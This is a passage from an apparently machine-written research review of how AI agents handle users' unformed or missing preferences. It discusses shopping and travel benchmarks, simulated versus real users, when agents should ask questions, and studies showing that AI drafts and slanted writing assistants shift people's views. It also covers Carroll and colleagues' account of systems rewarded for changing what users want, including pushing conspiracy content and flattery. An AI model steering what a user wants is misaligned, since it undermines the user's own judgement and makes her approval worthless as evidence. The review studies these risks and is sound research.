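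Other design choices in CoShop probably make its simulated shoppers harder to help than real people. CoShop assigns features to the three types by comparing a person's past purchases with the catalogue. A feature counts as credence if it is rare in the catalogue or if the person chose it less often than expected from the catalogue. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, and whether a garment is vegan is a credence feature for every simulated clothes shopper to whom it applies. Real readers can usually name authors they like, and vegans know what the word means. Part of the gap between 57.0% and 27.7% may therefore come from simulated shoppers who couldn't answer questions that real people would find easy.

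### Different gaps, different scores

CoShop tests only wishes that are missing at the start. *ACCORD* allows a comparison between kinds of gap because it includes withheld details, requests the agent cannot satisfy, flexible wishes that the user would partly give up, and triggered preferences, which are its nearest equivalent of unformed ones.

The test has 100 shopping scenarios, set in a simulated shop with over a million products, and 100 travel scenarios, in which the agent makes two to four bookings, choosing each from about 14 options. A language model plays the user. It states a withheld detail only if the agent asks about it, accepts a fallback only after learning that its original wish is impossible, and reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the relevant feature.

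The next table gives the average score for each kind of wish in the tasks that agents completed. A score of 1 means the result fully met the wish. For an infeasible request, the score depends on whether the result met the fallback.

| Model | Withheld detail | Flexible wish | Infeasible request | Triggered preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
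| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| **Travel** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

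*ACCORD* concludes that triggered preferences are the hardest kind for every model in both settings, but its scores support this only for shopping. In travel, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on infeasible requests than on triggered preferences, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly on both. Only Llama 3.1 70B clearly did worst on triggered preferences.

The design of the scenarios may explain the difference. In travel, one option in each small set satisfies every wish, so an agent that gets the other wishes right may book it and satisfy a triggered preference by luck. The researchers guarded against this for infeasible requests by adding a decoy that meets every wish except the fallback. In a shop with over a million products, an agent is unlikely to find the right niche feature by chance. The 100 shopping scenarios contain only 35 triggered preferences, so small differences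 between models' scores on them mean little.

The simulated user caused some failures. In the researchers' checks, it revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where it should have. These lapses would lower even a perfect agent's score, but not to 0.2. The agents also sent few messages, which left them few chances to mention a feature the user had not thought of. In a typical shopping task, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user none and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent two.

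The researchers also tried prompting agents to declare before each step whether they were uncertain about any relevant preference, then message the user if they were and act if they weren't. This raised the overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and setting, by at most 0.03, and lowered it in the other five. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions in the travel tasks that it completed 22.5% of them, down from 95.7%. The prompt may not have helped with triggered preferences because an agent can be sure of every wish the user has expressed without suspecting that another will emerge, and so declare no uncertainty.

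### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

CoShop and *ACCORD* both test agents with language models that play people. Two studies have compared such simulations with real participants on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline.

The first experiment in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so an agent's score depends partly on which model plays the customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 31% of the tasks that it had always failed with simulated customers, and in only 39% of those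 where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers.

Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because the researchers picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and it might well have succeeded at a few of these on a sixth. Chance is a less likely explanation for other differences. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages and real ones in 9.8%, and the simulated customers were polite about twice as often. In a review of 45 failures of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and they found that real people misunderstood instructions or followed them only in part.

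The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted the results for the second group less accurately. Seshadri and colleagues used one agent, in English, on one type of task, so these gaps could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. Each simulator was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings of the agent matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start and to cooperate even after the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues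 call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

The simulated users in the CoShop and *ACCORD* tests follow rules that stop them from giving everything away at the start, and a real shopper may be more forthcoming. She might also notice a feature in a photograph that the agent did not mention, look up a term she doesn't know, or change her mind, which a CoShop user never does. Some of these differences would raise the scores and others would lower them, and nobody has measured their total effect, so we can't correct for them by simply marking the scores down. Comparisons between conditions, such as GPT-5.2 with and without preferences that need examples, are more trustworthy than any single score, but they still depend on the rules.

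The people in the τ-bench studies were also acting, each trying to achieve a written goal they had been given, such as booking a flight on particular terms. These studies can show how a simulated user differs from a person who knows what they want, but they provide little evidence of how well it imitates someone who is still working that out.

Later models may do better. *ACCORD* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models' gains on *HIL-BENCH* suggest that models are getting better at asking for missing information. But showing someone an option she has not imagined is a different skill, so those gains may not carry over to it.

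### Training agents to help, and asking real people

Training might help where prompting does little. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from vague to specific. A user who wants an essay with "a unique tone" might later realise that she wants it to be personal but composed, and later still that it should reveal a lot while remaining emotionally restrained. She can express only the wishes she has already discovered, so asking what kind of unique tone she wants doesn't help. But a draft that is far too emotional can show her that she does want something personal. Several drafts that each come close can together have the same effect, since people learn from seeing what they don't want.

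Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to help users discover what they want in creative writing, technical writing and drawing. During training, a response earned one point for each wish it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for being too long. The trained models helped simulated users discover around 10% more of their wishes than the best alternatives, in conversations that were 32% shorter. Telling the untrained models to support discovery had mixed results. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0% of the wishes. Llama mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This may help explain why the prompt in *ACCORD* did not work, because an agent can detect that a preference is missing and still choose the wrong way to find it.

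Kim and colleagues then had 75 crowdworkers complete writing tasks with the models. The workers did not know which model they were using. Those who worked with the trained models were more satisfied and finished faster, and some said the model seemed to anticipate what they wanted. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can help real people who are still working out what they want. However, the study covers short writing tasks rather than long delegated jobs, and the writers could react to every response, whereas the charity director may not look at anything until the letters are finished.

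Satisfaction at the end of a session is also a limited measure. The shifts in preference that Simon and colleagues found had mostly worn off within a week, so a writer might be less pleased with the essay by then. Kim and colleagues' simulated users had all their preferences from the start and only needed a draft to bring them out. The researchers acknowledge that real users may arrive with no direction, in which case the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. A satisfied writer may have found the tone she was looking for or come to like the one the model gave her.

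## Does the agent's work shape the preference it then follows?

The doubt about satisfied writers applies to any delegated task in which a person decides what she wants partway through. Suppose the agent shows the charity director a sample letter thanking Mrs Hughes for her gift of £25. The director had no view on whether letters should mention the amount, and she approves the sample, though she might have approved one without the amount just as readily. The agent then writes 400 letters following a preference that it helped shape by choosing the sample.

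The main objection to settling a user's wishes in the middle of a task is that the agent's work may shape them. If people form preferences in response to what they see, whoever chooses what they see influences those preferences, and people's approval afterwards is weak evidence that they got what they wanted. An agent with no agenda can have this influence just by showing one letter and not another. How serious the objection is depends on how much such choices affect people and whether simple precautions help.

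### Routes of influence

An early draft can narrow what a person imagines afterward. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers a design brief and showed some of them an example solution. The brief for a spill-proof coffee cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both. Engineers who saw the example tended to copy its features, including the forbidden ones. Researchers now use "design fixation" to mean this tendency to stay close to an early solution.

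AI image generators may strengthen design fixation, though they might also weaken it by making variety easier to produce. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), 60 people sketched ideas for a chatbot's appearance. Those with an AI image generator stayed closer to the example they had seen and produced fewer, less varied ideas. Some built their prompts from words in the brief, and the resulting images resembled the example in 44% of cases. Others moved away from the example but copied the AI's images instead. Other findings differ, and *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool, describes the experimental evidence on AI and fixation as contradictory.

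A sample also acts as a default, the option that takes effect unless someone objects. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When nothing was preselected and people had to choose, 79% agreed. A director approving the only letter on her screen is in much the same position as someone deciding whether to opt out.

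The order of options can matter too. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters the same web pages about candidates in different orders, and reported that a biased ranking could shift their preferences by 20% or more. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* extended the method to other subjects, starting with 378 people's views on artificial intelligence, and opinions again moved with the ranking. A director comparing two letters reads both, so order probably affects her less than it affects someone skimming thirty search results.

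Work already done can make a change look wasteful. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that could spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a better one. When $9 million had already been spent and the $1 million would finish the project, 85% said they would spend it. When there was no earlier project, 17% said so. The director has put no effort into the agent's letters, so she may be less reluctant to discard them. But she would have to check any new letters, which is a sensible reason to keep the old ones. If she approves the old letters late in the job, the agent can't tell whether she likes them or wants to avoid checking new ones.

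Explanations can also favour one answer. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with AI recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. In the third experiment, the recommendations came with short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Participants moved towards or away from the stereotypes, depending on the slant, and the effect was about as large as in an earlier experiment without explanations, so the explanations did not appear to help people resist the advice. This is a problem for technical choices such as paper type, where the director needs someone's explanation to form a view.

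### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments on writing provide the most direct evidence that AI help can change people's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

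In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced. The assistant's effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, so haste explains part of it, but the assistant also influenced the posts of people who took four to six minutes.

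In a larger 2026 study on more divisive subjects, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about standardised tests, the death penalty, votes for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified crops and fracking. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views before they wrote, so they could observe the change directly. According to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), only 30.8% of participants rejected the suggestions in one experiment and 35.3% in the other. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

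Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggest how this happens. After writing with a slanted assistant, 19 people talked through a replay of their session. Suggestions appeared whenever participants paused, and they began judging whether they agreed with the text on the screen instead of working out what they thought, a much easier test for an idea to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another wrote against a suggestion they disagreed with, so the assistant had still chosen the topic.

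Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even after the researchers allowed for text copied from the assistant. Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. The director can also reject or edit anything in her letters, so she could easily feel in control too.

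These experiments differ from delegated work because the researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, and suggestions that interrupt a writer may affect her more than a finished draft does. The effect on opinions was also modest, about ten percentage points in the 2023 survey, and it may not last, since most of the shifts that Simon and colleagues measured in their job-choice experiments soon faded. But the director may be easier to influence than these participants were, because she had no opinion about gift amounts, while most people already have some opinion of social media.

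Drafts prompt new preferences in ordinary work too. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace who introduced each requirement in 638 real conversations with AI systems. People did 75% to 89% of the work of setting goals, but the models contributed more as goals became more specific. In a small sample of requirements sorted by hand, 60% of those that users had stated under the assistant's influence followed something the assistant had produced, such as a draft. This fits the idea that people find out what they want by reacting to drafts, but it can't show whether a different draft would have led them to want something else.

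### An agent that never asks

Even if samples and questions steer people, an agent can't stay neutral by following the brief and asking nothing, because the letters will either mention the amount or leave it out. An agent that chooses silently still sets a default, and the director may never learn that there was a choice.

Even a narrow instruction leaves an agent room to shape the preference it then follows. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. In a separate study with human writers, extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study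 finds* reports that models also shifted the position of social media posts on contested topics when rewriting them, despite instructions to keep the meaning.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues found that agents introduced a smaller share of requirements than chat assistants did (5.33% compared with 33.11% in writing tasks). The researchers take this to mean that agents show less initiative in shaping goals. But their method counts explicit requirements, so it could miss a choice that an agent builds into a file without comment. In a simulation, the assistant's share rose from 24.5% to 42.9% when it had to send a message before using any tool, which gave it more chances to make proposals. An agent that communicates more may therefore have more influence that the delegator can see, and perhaps less hidden influence.

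Vague instructions also leave more choices to the assistant. When the researchers prompted a simulated user to give only loose directions, the assistant's share of requirements rose from about 31% to 70%. People may not notice how much they have handed over. Ten volunteers planned trips with an AI system. After inspecting an analysis of the conversation, they rated their own part in carrying out the plan 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The group was small, and seeing the scores on the screen may have influenced the ratings.

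### Whose wishes count when they change?

Perhaps the director's wishes should count as they were before she saw a letter, or as they are while the work goes on, or as they stand when it is finished. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine what follows from each answer. They begin with a standard model in which a system acts step by step and a reward function scores each step. They then let the person's state of mind, written θ, change over time, partly because of what the system does. Someone in a different state of mind may score the same action differently. Over *H* steps, the total to maximise is

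*U* = Σ *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The formula is incomplete until someone says which θ does the scoring.

Suppose the charity will send three mailings, and the director starts out mildly against stating amounts. She scores a mailing with amounts at −1 and one without at 0. If she sends one with amounts, she gets used to them and scores such mailings at +1 from then on.

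| Whose wishes count | Three mailings with amounts | Three mailings without |
|---|---|---|
| The director's at the start | −3 | 0 |
| The director's at the time of each mailing | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 | 0 |
| The director's at the end | +3 | 0 |

Her initial wishes favour leaving amounts out, while the other two standards favour changing her mind. The final-wishes standard favours this even if there is only one mailing, because it judges the whole job by the preferences she has after getting used to amounts. Carroll and colleagues consider this standard the most open to abuse, since it ignores the person's earlier preferences. They compare it to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge finished responses, and suggest that this may help explain why models flatter. A director who judges her letters only once they are finished is applying the same standard.

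Scoring each step by the person's wishes at the time rewards any influence whose later gains outweigh its early losses, even though this method looks fairer. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would hate at first and later want more of. The first exposure loses 100 points and each later one earns 100, so over three or more steps the best strategy is to keep exposing him.

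Following Bob's initial wishes would protect him, but this approach has its own problems. If he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his wishes, it would keep feeding them to him and draw him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving an initial wish can also change the person who had it. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would be miserable as one. Following the director's initial standard would hold her to a guess she made before reading any letters.

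The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. The most cautious standard allows an action only if every version of the person who could result would consider it at least as good as having no system at all. This standard is hard to apply to the mailing, because leaving the amount out is still a way of writing the letter rather than doing nothing.

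The same numbers can also describe different events. The director might have got used to seeing amounts through repetition, or donors might have written to say they needed the figure for their tax returns. Most people would call the second case learning. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, in which changing the story can make the same influence look welcome. The agent therefore can't tell from the mathematics whether it has misled her, because that depends on how her view changed.

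In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong target. They object to the usual model of choice with random errors, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β *E*[*U*(*c*)]). Here *E*[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected value to the person, and β runs from 0, for random choice, to infinity, for perfect choice. If people chose this way, the agent could learn the director's wishes more precisely with every letter she approved. But if the agent's first sample swayed her, all 400 approvals share the same bias, and the agent learns little more from them than from the first one.

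Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. This suits the mailing quite well, since a good human assistant wouldn't present one letter as if no other were possible. It also shifts attention from the director's final verdict to how the agent helped her reach it, which the scores left out. However, standards for assistants don't determine whether a letter should mention £25, and people disagree about the standards too. A busy director may think a good assistant simply decides. The paper is a broad research agenda with brief arguments, so it doesn't show that role standards would work better in practice.

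### Do the safeguards work?

The simplest reply to the objection is to show several contrasting drafts. If the director reads one letter with the amount and one without, the agent has much less influence over which she prefers. But the agent still chooses the range, and drafts from one model may be less varied than they look. In Bhat and colleagues' study, people who wrote with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions all shifted essays in a similar direction, towards a kind of text that none of the human writers had produced. The agent should therefore vary the unsettled choice on purpose, for instance by adding a letter that describes what the gift paid for without giving the sum. Rough samples might also help, an idea *Inkspire* explores by showing designers less finished AI images.

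Another reply is to let the director react before the agent recommends anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. These figures don't show how much answering first helped them keep their answers in the other two-thirds of disagreements, and the director may give up a new opinion about letters more easily. But the agent at least learns what she thought before its advice. If she needs technical information to form a view, the agent can give her the best reason for each option before it states its own choice.

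The agent could also record her wishes at the start and compare them with the result, since she can't reliably recall them afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues asked people after the writing task what they had believed before it, and even those recollections had shifted slightly towards the assistant's position, by 14% of a standard deviation. A written record would reveal a change in her wishes but not prevent it. Participants in Williams-Ceci's second experiment had stated their views beforehand, and their views still moved.

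A record can also do harm if it commits the director to a preference she doesn't have. It should contain the purposes she is sure of, such as wanting donors to feel that someone noticed their gift, and leave out wording she hasn't considered. At the end, the agent can point out that she wanted the letters to feel personal and that every one now opens with a sum of money. She may realise that she drifted, or she may say that she has changed her mind for good reason, so the record shouldn't be binding.

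General warnings look like the weakest safeguard, because they failed in the 2026 experiments. How people think of the system may still matter. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions when the researchers presented it as having values. But people who rely less on suggestions can still be swayed by them, as were the participants who argued against the assistant's points.

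Waiting is an easy precaution that delegated work often allows. If most shifts in preference caused by a single decision fade, the agent can finish the letters in the afternoon and ask for her final approval the next morning, before anything goes to the printer. A view she still holds then is better evidence of what she wants than one she formed with the draft in front of her. She can also compare the draft with something the agent didn't choose, such as last year's mailing or a letter she kept from another charity.

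## When should an agent stop and ask?

Showing the director several letters takes up her time, and holding the mailing until the next morning delays the job. Any question the agent asks her has the same drawbacks. Whether a question is worth asking depends on its value of information, the expected gain from learning the answer before acting rather than acting without it.

### What a question is worth

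Suppose the agent has just found the 140 pairs of donors who share an address and is about to write to each person separately. There is a 40% chance that the director would want something else, and redoing the letters would then take 60 minutes. Asking her takes 5 minutes. If the agent guesses, the expected rework is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes, so asking saves 19 minutes on average.

In general, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that its guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from asking. With these invented figures, it should ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/60, or one in twelve. If it is 95% sure, it should continue with the letters without asking.

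The calculation assumes that someone can still redo the letters, which is no longer possible once they are posted. If the charity would then have to spend ten hours apologising for a wrong letter, a five-minute question is worth asking even at a 1% chance of error.

It also assumes that the agent has noticed the choice, that the director answers promptly, and that her answer is right, any of which can be false.

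### How much do agents gain by asking?

Pu and colleagues measured the gain from asking in *LHAW*, their study of agents working from incomplete instructions. They turned complete tasks from three existing tests into 285 incomplete ones. Agents call software tools to answer requests in MCP-Atlas, do office work in a simulated company in TheAgentCompany, and repair real software in SWE-Bench Pro.

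A language model picked out removable details in each instruction. It scored each one on how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right value, then deleted one or two. In one payroll task, it deleted the words telling the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings but left the request for a column called "Total Earnings".

An agent might well guess that missing detail, so the researchers did not rely on the scores. They ran agents on each candidate several times and sorted the candidates by the results. Of the final 285 tasks, agents always failed 121 without the missing detail, had mixed results on 94, and reliably completed 70. The researchers discarded any deletion that only produced a different, complete task, such as shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users".

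They then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table gives the average success rate across models, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Test | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

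Most of the gain from asking came from tasks where the agents could not guess the missing information. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14% to 70% on tasks in the always-failed group, but only from 90% to 100% on tasks that agents could complete anyway. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the second group when it could ask, although the drop was only two tasks in twenty.

Agents that asked more questions did not reliably benefit more. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that its user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When it was told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It kept about two-thirds of the gain with half the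 questions, presumably because it dropped the less useful ones first.

The wording of an incomplete instruction also matters. In a side experiment on TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when a detail was missing and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. Someone delegating a task who isn't sure of a detail may do better to say so than to use a vague phrase.

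### Training an agent to ask useful questions

A system can learn to ask fewer and better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to watch an agent at work on customer-service tasks and decide, after each action, whether to put a question to the user. The reward for a question was

*R* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)],

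where *G* is a written statement of what the user really wants, *L* here is the length of that statement, *x* is everything that has happened so far, and *Q* and *A* are the question and the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal look more likely to the model, and zero if the model asks nothing.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was no higher than with no questions. As the researchers raised the limit on questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to long exchanges distracting the agent. The gains are small and come from 165 tasks, most of which the agents failed regardless of what they asked.

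Information gain is also not quite the same as the value of information, because a question is valuable only if some possible answer would lead the agent to act differently. Asking the director which fundraising event she most wants to repeat would reveal a lot about her plans, but her answer wouldn't change any of the letters.

### How delay reduces the value of an answer

An answer that arrives halfway through the job can change only the work that remains, unless the agent goes back. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound:

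VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

VOI(*t*) is the value of an answer at time *t*, VOI(0) is its value at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the commitment, meaning the share of the work that already depends on the missing answer.

For the pairs of donors, an answer would save an expected 24 minutes if the agent asked before writing any letters. Once it has written half of the 280 affected letters, a wrong guess has already lost 30 of the 60 minutes, so an answer can save at most 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes. Once it has written four-fifths, an answer can save at most 4.8 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes to ask.

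| Letters already written | Most an answer can save | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Half | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Four-fifths | 4.8 minutes | −0.2 minutes |

This calculation measures commitment as a share of the whole job. Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far. Read literally, their definition makes commitment 100% as soon as the first action depends on the missing answer. The bound on the answer's value is then zero, though their own results show that answers arriving after one action are very useful.

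The bound also treats all actions alike. Once the agent has written every letter, the formula assigns no value to a question, even though the agent has not posted them. Posting them is a single action that carries most of the possible harm, so a question just before it may be the most valuable one in the job. An agent should therefore consider how much harm the remaining steps could do, as well as how many there are.

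Gulati and colleagues used the idea of commitment to predict how quickly an answer loses value for different kinds of missing information, but they did not measure commitment. A missing goal, such as the format of a report, affects nearly everything that follows, so an answer about it should lose value quickly. A missing input, such as which file to read, affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the file by searching.

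### An experiment on the timing of answers

To test these predictions, the researchers took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in each run, in a message from the user such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for the detail, so the results do not depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

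The experiment had seven conditions. The agent received the full instruction, never received the missing detail, or received it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the full instruction. Three attempts at each condition gave 6,048 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

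The table shows the proportion of cases, each being one model working on one task, in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Agents could lack a goal, an input, a constraint (a rule or threshold), or context.

| Missing information | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
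| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
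| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The pattern is clearest on MCP-Atlas when the goal is missing. Agents that never learned the goal succeeded in 40% of cases. Those that learned it 10% of the way through succeeded in 78%, almost as many as those that had it from the start, but those that learned it at 30% succeeded in only 50%. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all the models chose the wrong format unless told otherwise. A message at 10% corrected them immediately. By 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished.

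Scores fell more slowly for missing inputs, from 46% when agents received them 10% of the way through the run to 36% at both 30% and 50%. Agents that never received them scored 33%. Agents could partly make up for a missing input by exploring, for example by searching a database for the customer table.

The goal result is based on 18 cases, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five cases. Runs on MCP-Atlas were also only 6 to 20 actions long, so a message sent 10% of the way through usually arrived after a single action. The finding therefore roughly means that an agent should confirm the goal before it begins. It gives little idea of how long an agent could wait to ask in a job of several hundred actions.

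Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that an agent that gets an answer of any kind after the middle of a run does worse than one that never gets it. The full results do not support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers at 70% and 90% of the run beat no answer for every kind of missing information, by between 0.12 and 0.35. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals made almost no difference, and the drop for answers about inputs at 90% comes to two or three cases out of 28. The body of the paper is more careful, reporting no sharp point after which an answer becomes useless and no support for the idea that late answers about constraints do harm overall.

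The SWE-Bench Pro results may somewhat overstate how useful late answers are. Some of the tasks took a single action, so a "late" message arrived at the same time as an early one. The results are also noisy, since agents that never received the missing context did better than those that had it from the start. But the finding about late answers is plausible, because an agent can keep revising a code fix until it submits it.

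Late answers can still cause errors. In one TheAgentCompany task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give all figures in thousands. They sometimes introduced rounding errors when they converted the figures they had already produced.

The researchers also estimated how much work a late answer wastes by counting actions the agent took before the answer that it did not take when it had the full instruction. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. They treat these figures as upper limits because an agent that explores in the wrong place may still learn something it needs.

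### Do agents ask at the right time?

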